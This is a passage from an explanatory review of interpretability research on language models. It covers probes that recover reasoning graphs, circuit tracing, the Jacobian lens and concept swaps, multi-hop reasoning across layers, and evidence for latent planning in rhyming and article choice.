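Three probes predict a statement's depth, the distance between two statements, and whether an arrow joins them directly. Distance here means the length of the longest path along the arrows, so statements on separate branches have none. This changes several values for the pens:

| Pair | Fewest links, ignoring direction | Longest path along the arrows | Direct arrow |
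|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | none | no |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | no |
| A and E | 2 | 3 | no |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | yes |
| C and E | 1 | 2 | yes |
| D and E | 1 | 1 | yes |

The last column shows why the method needs a separate probe for arrows. C has a direct arrow to E, but the longest path between them goes through D. To rebuild a graph, the method treats the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the answer, gives every other statement its most likely outgoing arrow, and adds other arrows that pass set thresholds.

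Most of the evidence comes from ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles with proofs. A typical puzzle has facts such as "Fiona is cold", rules such as "If someone is cold then they are green", and a statement to judge true or false. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three probes improved quickly through the early layers, peaked near layer 25 and then declined slightly. The pattern was similar on GSM8K.

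The positions of statements near the start of a proof were easiest to read from earlier layers, and the positions of those near the conclusion from later layers. Ye and colleagues found roughly the opposite order in their word-problem model, where early layers held reliable information about quantities close to the question. The two studies measured different properties, so this only hints that the networks work through problems in different directions.

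The researchers compared their probes with three baselines. One gave the model the statement without the problem, another replaced the activations with simple word features, and the third shuffled the labels. All three did much worse than the probes on ProofWriter, and shuffling the labels removed nearly all the signal. The first two did somewhat better on GSM8K, where the wording is more informative. For example, a reader can guess that "36 pens remain" comes last.

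### Graphs during generation and a steering test

The method can also track changes as a model writes. The researchers stopped Qwen3-14B at various points in its ProofWriter solutions and tried to rebuild the graph. At first, the graph was about equally hard to recover whether the solution ended in a correct or incorrect answer. As the model wrote, the graph became easier to recover in solutions that ended correctly, with little change in the others. This improvement often came before the final answer and was greater in larger Qwen3 models.

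At this stage, though, the input includes part of a written solution. A correct solution states more of the true dependencies, so the probe may be detecting structure that a human reader could also find in the text. Running a probe on the words alone at each point would show how much the activations add.

A steering test provides more direct evidence. After Qwen3-4B had written 384 tokens, the researchers found where it had mentioned statements from the correct proof. They changed the layer-21 activations at those places by at most 0.1% of their size, in the direction that brought the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph, and let the model continue. In some runs they repeated this after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

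The test used 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, with three new continuations of each. These are the numbers of correct continuations out of 363:

| Steering points | Originally wrong | Originally right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

Steering at all three points raised accuracy from 13% to 20% on the problems the model originally got wrong. The results in the last column are nearly constant, so steering probably didn't simply push the model toward a different answer. But the method needs the correct graph, which contains information about the proof, so steering may have acted as a hint.

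The paper also reports no comparison with random changes of the same size. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show why one is needed in their paper *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tried to steer Qwen3-14B between kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and induction. Their chosen directions produced an accuracy recovery of 40.0%, while random ones averaged 31.7%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.286).

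### What else could make a graph readable

Different controls address different alternative explanations, and neither study used all of them:

| Alternative explanation | Suitable control | H-Probes | Reasoning DAG Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task itself | Shuffled labels | Yes | Yes |
| A statement's wording gives away its place | The statement without the problem | No | Yes |
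| The probe reads position in the text | Comparisons at the same position | No | Partly, before generation |
| The problem text supplies the structure | An untrained network, or the same one before it learned the task | No | No |
| The labels reflect an annotator's solution | Graphs made without a judge model | Tree task | ProofWriter and code |
| The model doesn't use the structure | Ablation or steering, compared with random changes | Yes | Steering only |

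Predicting shuffled labels is a control task, one that a probe can do well on only by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced these tasks and a measure called selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A probe with high selectivity depends on the activations, but it may be using something in them other than the property of interest.

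Structural probes are known to be skewed by word position. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. A gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes still recovered grammar much better than a baseline that used word order alone, so position is unlikely to fully explain their accuracy.

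*H-Probes* could use a control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). That study trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would lead to success when patched into another run. Patching in activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so it shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, so they had picked up more than position. An equivalent test for the tree walks would shuffle the true distances among pairs of nodes that are the same number of places apart.

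The possibility that the structure comes from the problem text is harder to rule out. ProofWriter's rules state the arrows almost explicitly. A network that connects "Fiona is green" with the rule about cold people may give the two statements about Fiona similar activations without proving anything. Many statements from the start of a proof also repeat a sentence of the problem word for word, and a network can detect the repetition without representing the statement's place in the proof. A baseline that gives the model only the statement would remove both this cue and the real structure, so it cannot separate them. Instead, one could test the probes only on derived statements, or change one word in a rule so that the graph changes but nearly all the text stays the same.

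An earlier study used a better baseline. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for reasoning trees in attention patterns, and measured every score relative to that of an untrained network:

(score − untrained score) ÷ (1 − untrained score).

The study also compared GPT-2 before and after it learned to find, for example, the third-smallest number in a list. On this scale, the probe's score for identifying the three smallest numbers rose from 13% to 92%. The lists contained the same information both times, so the increase came from what the model had learned to do with it. On ProofWriter, however, the study covered only proofs with at most one level of inference.

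The labels are also a problem, because in both studies a language model produced the GSM8K graphs from written solutions, and Lee and colleagues found that automatic annotators often get arrows wrong. Random errors would weaken the correlations, so the true correlation on GSM8K could be stronger than 0.29. But an annotator that tends to link each step to the one before would make distance resemble position, which could strengthen the correlations.

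For its programming problems, *LLMs Think with DAGs* uses a parser instead of a judge to trace which lines of a reference program use which earlier results. Graph scores during generation broadly tracked later correctness on these problems too, though less cleanly than on ProofWriter. But even an exact graph describes only one solution, so a network that solves the problem another way could look disorganized.

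### Graphs that a model doesn't use

Even if a probe recovers a graph under all these controls, the model may not use that graph to produce its answer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on grammar, where they have been used longest, in 32 models. How well a probe recovered parse trees did not significantly predict how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair. For difficult sentences, the paper also checked whether the probe had found the link that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40% to 60% of the time.

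In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap within a single probe that predicts whether a statement is true. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features the probe relied on most were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Ablating these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, while ablating an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%.

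Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied the closest case to a dependency graph in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long random walk between neighbouring squares, written as a list of words. The activations for the words gradually took on the layout of the grid. Models could continue the walk when it was already part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a new reply. The grid was equally readable from the activations in both conditions.

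Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a simple rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked for one more pair. The four open models they tested did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some scored above 75%. They could learn the rule, but they made little use of the grid represented in their activations to apply it.

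## Interventions on hidden steps in large models

A model may barely use information that a probe can detect, as with Lepori and colleagues' grid. Researchers therefore also change hidden sub-results in large models and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a link between the two cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs of both routes in a single forward pass.

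The researchers used a method called circuit tracing. One neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognizable concept, and people can label these by reading the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, the researchers work back from the output and calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones. Then they drop the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

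In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas features and the capital-city group together promote "Austin". The shortcut is a direct connection from the Dallas features to those that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

The graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-city group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-city group made the model continue with words that weren't capitals. For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on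 the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento", so the second hop evidently takes its input from the Texas features. The test doesn't measure how much this shortcut normally contributes. The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, which works against "Austin" more than removing the Texas features would. This stronger suppression could overwhelm a shortcut that matters in an ordinary run.

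The Dallas example was also chosen from the method's successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so the graph doesn't show why one position attends to another.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Circuit tracing requires a very large substitute network and a lot of manual labelling. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a simpler tool. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens translates activations into words, but it first corrects for the different formats that layers use. Anthropic's researchers build and apply it in four steps:

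1. They work out how a tiny change to the activations at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, both at the same position and at every later one. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
2. They average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives one matrix per layer: J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.
3. They multiply a new activation by this matrix and apply the model's usual conversion into word probabilities: lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).
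4. They rank the words.

The averaging in the second step separates a concept from its use in one text. In a question about legs, activations that represent a spider also make "8" more likely. Few of the 1,000 texts ask about legs, so that effect mostly disappears from the average. The lens keeps the general tendency of those activations to make the model write "spider", now or later. The logit lens amounts to skipping the first two steps and using an identity matrix for J_ℓ. A "tuned lens", which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, tended to skip ahead to the answer and miss the intermediate results.

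The lens also gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, so researchers can exchange one concept for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V, calculate how much of each the activation h contains, c = V⁺h, and exchange the two amounts:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two numbers in c. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions would stay the same.

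About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a few word directions can express. They compare it to the "global workspace" that one theory of the brain proposes as the basis of conscious access, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

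### Intermediate results during silent reasoning

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the model's answer, 8, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. After the swap, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

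Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6", it would also be swapping the answers, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

In another check, the researchers started without the lens and averaged activations for each bridge entity over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each average into a part that word directions could express, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the word directions at their original values, so most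 of the effect came from the part that word directions could express.

Longer calculations have several intermediate results, so the order in which the model computes them can be tested too. Opus 4.5 correctly completes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49, without writing any steps. The lens ranks 21 first about 71% of the way up the network, 42 first at about 79%, and 49 first only in the last layers. In activation patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer. However, all three numbers begin to rise in the ranking together well before 21 reaches the top, so the model may have rough candidates for the later results before it settles on the earlier ones.

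The lens can also follow a calculation while the model writes about something else. Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successively higher layers.

Swapping works better for some concepts than for others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing France with China changed the answers to four questions about the country to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In the full test, with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent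 them in directions that the lens misses. A failed attempt to swap 54 for 60 in the pens problem would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not computed 54.

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" showed up about equally often whether the model had to name a famous author who wrote in that language or just continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

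The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a band of layers. This barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell to near zero with the widest band. On GSM8K, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They conclude that writing down intermediate results reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

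Part of the difference between written solutions and direct answers may come from how the test treats them. To avoid blocking words the model was about to write, the researchers left in place any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. In a written solution to the pens problem, this would protect "54" just before the model writes it, but nothing would protect it in a direct answer.

### Objections to the workspace results

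Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. One of them, an interpretability researcher, reproduced several of the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. This researcher found the evidence for hidden intermediate results convincing but raised several problems.

One alternative explanation is that there is no second hop. In "the capital of the country that makes champagne", the word "champagne" might activate a general association with France, and "capital" an association with capital cities. Adding the two would give Paris without the model ever identifying a country and looking up its capital. If so, swapping countries and swapping capitals should work about equally well in the same layers. The difference in depth counts against this explanation, although the two swaps did work about equally well in the same layers on some prompts in the Qwen reproduction.

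The lens can also be inaccurate. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it averages over contexts in which the model may represent a concept differently. It will therefore miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Such errors matter more in interventions than in reading, since a swap may leave part of the old concept in place and add something unrelated. The 30% of swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5 could have failed because the model skipped the bridge entity or because the lens had the wrong direction for it.

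The lens also shows which values a network holds, but not how it computes them. The reviewer considered it good for generating hypotheses but weaker for confirming them. In the arithmetic example, the researchers sampled only 25 layers, so the results may be less sharply separated than they look.

### Two-step tasks across the layers

Most of this evidence concerns facts and sums. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also split a procedure into steps when they must infer it from examples. They built 15 tasks that each combine two operations, such as finding the opposite of a word and capitalizing it, which turns "fast" into "Slow". Each prompt had five examples that showed only the input and the final output. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

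The first experiment blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. If the block starts at the bottom, the model can't identify the task, but by the layers near the top it has already extracted the information it needs. When the block started in between, the models often performed only one operation, such as answering "slow" without the capital. As the block moved upward, partial answers became rarer and complete ones more common, so the two curves crossed in an X. The models evidently extract the two rules at different depths.

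The second experiment, cross-task patching, tested whether the activations contain each rule in a reusable form. The researchers averaged the activations at the last position over many prompts for a combined task. They copied the average into prompts that required only one of the operations and had no examples, and calculated

strength = (patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) ÷ (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples).

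A strength of 1 means that the copied activations worked as well as real examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the best layer in each case:

| Combined task | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalize | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital of a country, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Opposite, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item in a list, then capital of that country | 0.44 | 0.98 |
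| Adjective in a list, then its opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item in a list, then its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the average of 0.66, but in every task one operation transfers almost completely and the other does not. A model could produce this pattern on the three list tasks without separate rules. If it applies the whole combined task to the single word "hoop", it will pick the last item, "hoop", and correctly give its first letter. If it does the same with a list when the test asks only for the last item, it will wrongly give a letter. The Spanish task is better evidence for separate rules, because a model that applied both operations to "fast" would answer in Spanish and fail the test for opposites.

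The third experiment tested the order in which the models apply the rules. In the logit lens results, the intermediate answer was most prominent in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This is weak evidence of two steps for some tasks, such as turning France into "paris", where the intermediate answer is "Paris" and a network might choose the word first and its spelling last. The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked up formatting instructions in ordinary requests fairly late, mainly between layers 17 and 20. The lens results are also correlational, unlike those from the swaps in Claude.

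The researchers acknowledge that they chose clearly different types of operations, which makes the X easier to see, and that larger models might behave differently.

### When no intermediate result appears

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write a two-hop task as g(f(x)) and ask when f(x) can be detected inside the model as it computes the answer. If x is a film, f(x) might be its director and g(f(x)) the director's year of birth. Their prompts contained ten pairs of inputs and answers and usually left f and g unnamed, since mentioning a director could make the model represent one. The main analysis used Llama 3 3B and included only examples where the model answered both hops and the full question correctly.

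The result depended on the task. When the model had to give the opposite of a word in Spanish, the logit lens clearly showed the English opposite before the Spanish one. When the model gave the year of birth of a film's director, the lens did not show the director. Results could differ even between tasks of the same form, such as adding 10 to a number and then doubling it, and adding 100 and then doubling it. Most examples showed the intermediate result either strongly or hardly at all, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on a scale where 1 means that the intermediate result reached the top of the lens's ranking in some layer.

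Across tasks, whether an intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). It was much more closely related to how the model represents words. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that, when added to the representation of any input, would approximate the representation of its answer. The better this vector worked, the weaker the sign of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65), and four other models showed similar correlations. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training can make a two-hop relation so direct that the model treats it as one step.

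Their measures may exaggerate the contrast between the Spanish and film tasks. A director's full name usually takes several tokens, so a lens that ranks single tokens can miss it more easily than a one-word opposite. The representations of different years may also be similar, so adding one vector could land near the right year without identifying it. The researchers got similar results with a second reading method and report interventions that support the distinction, so measurement error probably does not explain the whole contrast.

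### Answers that appear before the bridge entities

If a network resolves one hop after another, each bridge entity should become readable before the results that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on questions with two to four hops using Patchscopes, which copies an activation from the question into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue writing. The paper counts an entity as readable from the activation if the continuation names it.

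They looked at two positions in each question: the last token of the starting entity's name, and the last token of the whole question. The table gives the average earliest layer at which an entity was readable, for questions that the model answered correctly along with all their separate hops:

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Final answer, at the end of the question |
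|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In the last row, the final answer appears before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On three-hop questions, the answer came after the first bridge entity but before the second in both models. They found no inversion on two-hop questions. At the end of Llama 3's four-hop questions, the entities became readable in exactly the reverse of the expected order, with the answer in layer 4.24 and the first bridge entity in layer 19.43.

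One proposal is that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers extract the answer from them. Recall happens at every position, so the wording near the end of a question can bring up a likely answer before the model has worked through the hops. Because no position can attend to later ones, this answer can't help with hops at earlier positions, but it can still influence the final choice.

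Their causal test supports this account better in GPT-J than in Llama 3. They added noise to the starting entity, copied an activation from that run into the normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early layers at the end of the question had a large effect, which grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect there was much weaker than at the starting entity, although Llama 3 showed the clearest inversion. A model therefore may not rely on an early answer, even if a method can read it.

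The layer averages have weaknesses too. GPT-J's four-hop row is based on only 42 questions. Continuations from early layers are noisy, as the researchers acknowledge. If many long questions have common answers, such as well-known countries, the method may also sometimes produce the right answer by chance. The researchers tried to filter out such cases, and Llama 3's inversion on four-hop questions remained.

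### How these findings could fit together

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of questions. The tasks used by Yang and colleagues and by Khandelwal and Pavlick all have two hops, as do Anthropic's factual prompts. Liu and colleagues also found no inversion on two-hop questions. The studies also used different lenses on different models.

The Dallas graph suggests a more complete explanation, in which a network follows several routes at once. One route finds the bridge entity and uses it to look up the answer, while another connects the question's words directly to likely answers. The direct route can supply a candidate early, which the stepwise route can later confirm or replace. This would fit the arithmetic example, where 49 starts to rise in the ranking before 21 reaches the top. The direct route would dominate when training has tied the input closely to the answer, as Khandelwal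 and Pavlick suggest. It might also produce candidates sooner on longer questions, which contain more words associated with the answer.

On this account, results can become readable in a different order from the one in which the network depends on them. Researchers could test this by combining existing methods. They would find the layer where the answer to one of Liu and colleagues' four-hop questions first appears, then swap a bridge entity above that layer. If the answer changed to match, the early answer was only a candidate. If it stayed the same, and the same swap changed answers to other questions, the model had probably reached the answer without that bridge entity.

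### Using a written solution to steer a direct answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes a November 2026 experiment in which two researchers took activations from a model's written reasoning and used them when the same model had to answer immediately. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including word problems, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

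For each question, the model first wrote a chain of thought. The researchers then copied the activations from each of its tokens, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer. About 17% of these copies gave the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. The researchers averaged the activations that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻), and combined them into a direction for that question:

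d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

Before the model wrote anything, they turned the last activation of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length. The table gives average accuracy and the average number of tokens written:

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
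| Question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Average of the failed activations | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| One average direction per task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The directions outperformed the chains of thought they came from, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which activations counted as successes. A direction may therefore just point toward that answer. On a true-or-false question, for example, it might do little more than favour "True". The average direction for a task gave no improvement, and neither did a model trained to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt. The experiment shows that one change to the activations is often enough to produce a right answer, but not whether the model could find that change by itself.

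The change also comes late, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama, so only a few layers remain to carry out a chain of hidden steps before the model produces its first token. When a question required calculation, the models still wrote out some steps. Llama wrote 3 tokens per question on true-or-false expressions but 39 on GSM8K, compared with 179 in its usual chain of thought. In one GSM8K solution, it omitted most of the explanation but still wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". This suggests that the arithmetic still depended on written steps, though activations taken from the middle of a written solution might also have prompted the model to continue in the same style.

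## Tests of whether steps are planned before they are written

Suppose a model is about to write 4 × 6 = 24, the first line of the pens solution. Its internal state may already contain an outline of the remaining steps: count the other pens, add, take a third, subtract. Or it may contain only this multiplication, with the next step determined once 24 is in the text. The model can produce the same five lines either way.

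The two accounts differ in what the activations should contain before the first step. If the model has an outline, a probe should find something about the later steps, such as that a subtraction comes last, and changing that information should change those steps. If it doesn't, a probe should find only the next step, and later steps should become readable as the text approaches them. Neither account requires 36 to be readable at the start, since planning a calculation doesn't require having done it.

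A model could also compute later steps without storing them. Brinkmann and colleagues' small network seems to do this, climbing the tree again for every node it writes. Decoding a later step from a model's internal state before the model writes it is therefore not enough to show that the model keeps an outline and follows it.

### How far ahead probes can read

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on chains of thought from 12 tasks. Some tasks need an explicit procedure, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of 2s. Others are mathematics and logic problems, and the rest mostly test knowledge or reading. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model writes much shorter and more regular solutions, so the researchers treat its results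 as an upper limit on planning.

The Tele-Lens probe passes an activation through a small trained network. Separate versions predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning.

On the digit task, the answer stayed unreadable until the end. The probe was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, after the reward-trained model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 97% of the time after the last digit. The figures for Qwen3-32B were similar. On another task, where the model must determine whether a path connects two points in a set of one-way links, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

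On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe often found the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a rough "gist" because, on almost all tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. A probe may miss information that the model can use, so this comparison doesn't show how rough the early answer is. Still, when the researchers let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early probe was confident, it did so on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the digit problems, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

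*MicroLens* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4B as it answers a question that links two facts. At the question mark, the lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. For short chains of facts, the model may therefore reach the answer before it writes the steps.

For longer procedures, the late answers show that the model had not solved the problem in advance, but it may still have had an outline. A model that planned to go through the digits one by one would produce the same probe results. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers interrupted a model after each step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the whole solution. These results also don't rule out an outline.

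For each of the next two tokens, the reward-trained model's five most likely predictions included the correct token more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks with a repetitive format. But a model could have decided to add the two kinds of pen without having chosen the words for that step, so the other two probes are more relevant to outlines.

Reasoning length was also hard to predict on most tasks. The main exceptions were the digit task and another task with number lists, where a longer input needs a longer solution. Predictions were poor on the path task, where length depends on how far apart the two points are. This is reasonable evidence against a detailed outline of every step. The results don't rule out a coarse outline, because none of the probes were used to predict which sub-problems would come next.

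### A definition that requires an effect

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding future words in activations is not enough to call something planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model only needs a rule for the next number. Under their definition, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

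- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later, at least two tokens ahead.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would satisfy only the first condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

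Some evidence that plans become firmer as a model writes is doubtful under this definition. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models write lists of 60 random human heights, and used the models' activations to predict each height three numbers in advance. The predictions were much more accurate later in the list. Yan and colleagues suggest that a human-written prompt leaves a model uncertain about what should follow, and that the model's own text gradually reduces this uncertainty. But the models always chose the most likely token, which often leads to repetition, and a repeating list can be predicted even if the model has no plan.

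Hanna and Ameisen tested their own definition with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it can choose the right article only if it already has some information about the noun. All five Qwen3 models they tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

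Smaller models sometimes got the right word but did not choose the earlier words to fit it. Given a problem in which one dog remains, they could calculate the number but wrote "there are 1 dog" instead of "there is 1 dog".

The researchers then traced circuits much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Dallas and Austin. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that favour "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had originally got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not help. Cases with "a" hardly changed, presumably because a model can write the more common article by default.

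When the researchers held all other features fixed, the interventions had much weaker effects, which means that much of the "accountant" features' influence on the token "an" passes through the article features rather than acting directly. The example therefore involves a separate step and meets both conditions, but the plan extends only one word past the article.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer range. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

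When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and activated one for "green", the last word of the line changed only if they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which introduces the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a new word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning, but it doesn't show that the model always plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model wrote the others without planning or their substitute network failed to capture the features.

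The Qwen3 models showed less planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the new second lines did not lead into that rhyme any better than the original lines did. Near the end of the second line, the models typically retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. A few circuits contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", shortly before the phrase "in the night", but planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14B model.

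### Information that is present but unused

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separates two kinds of evidence. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the future rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output toward that rhyme.

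In the largest model tested from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better than a probe at the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In ordinary text, however, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone did.

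For the patching test, they used pairs such as a line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". This table shows how often the second line took the copied rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
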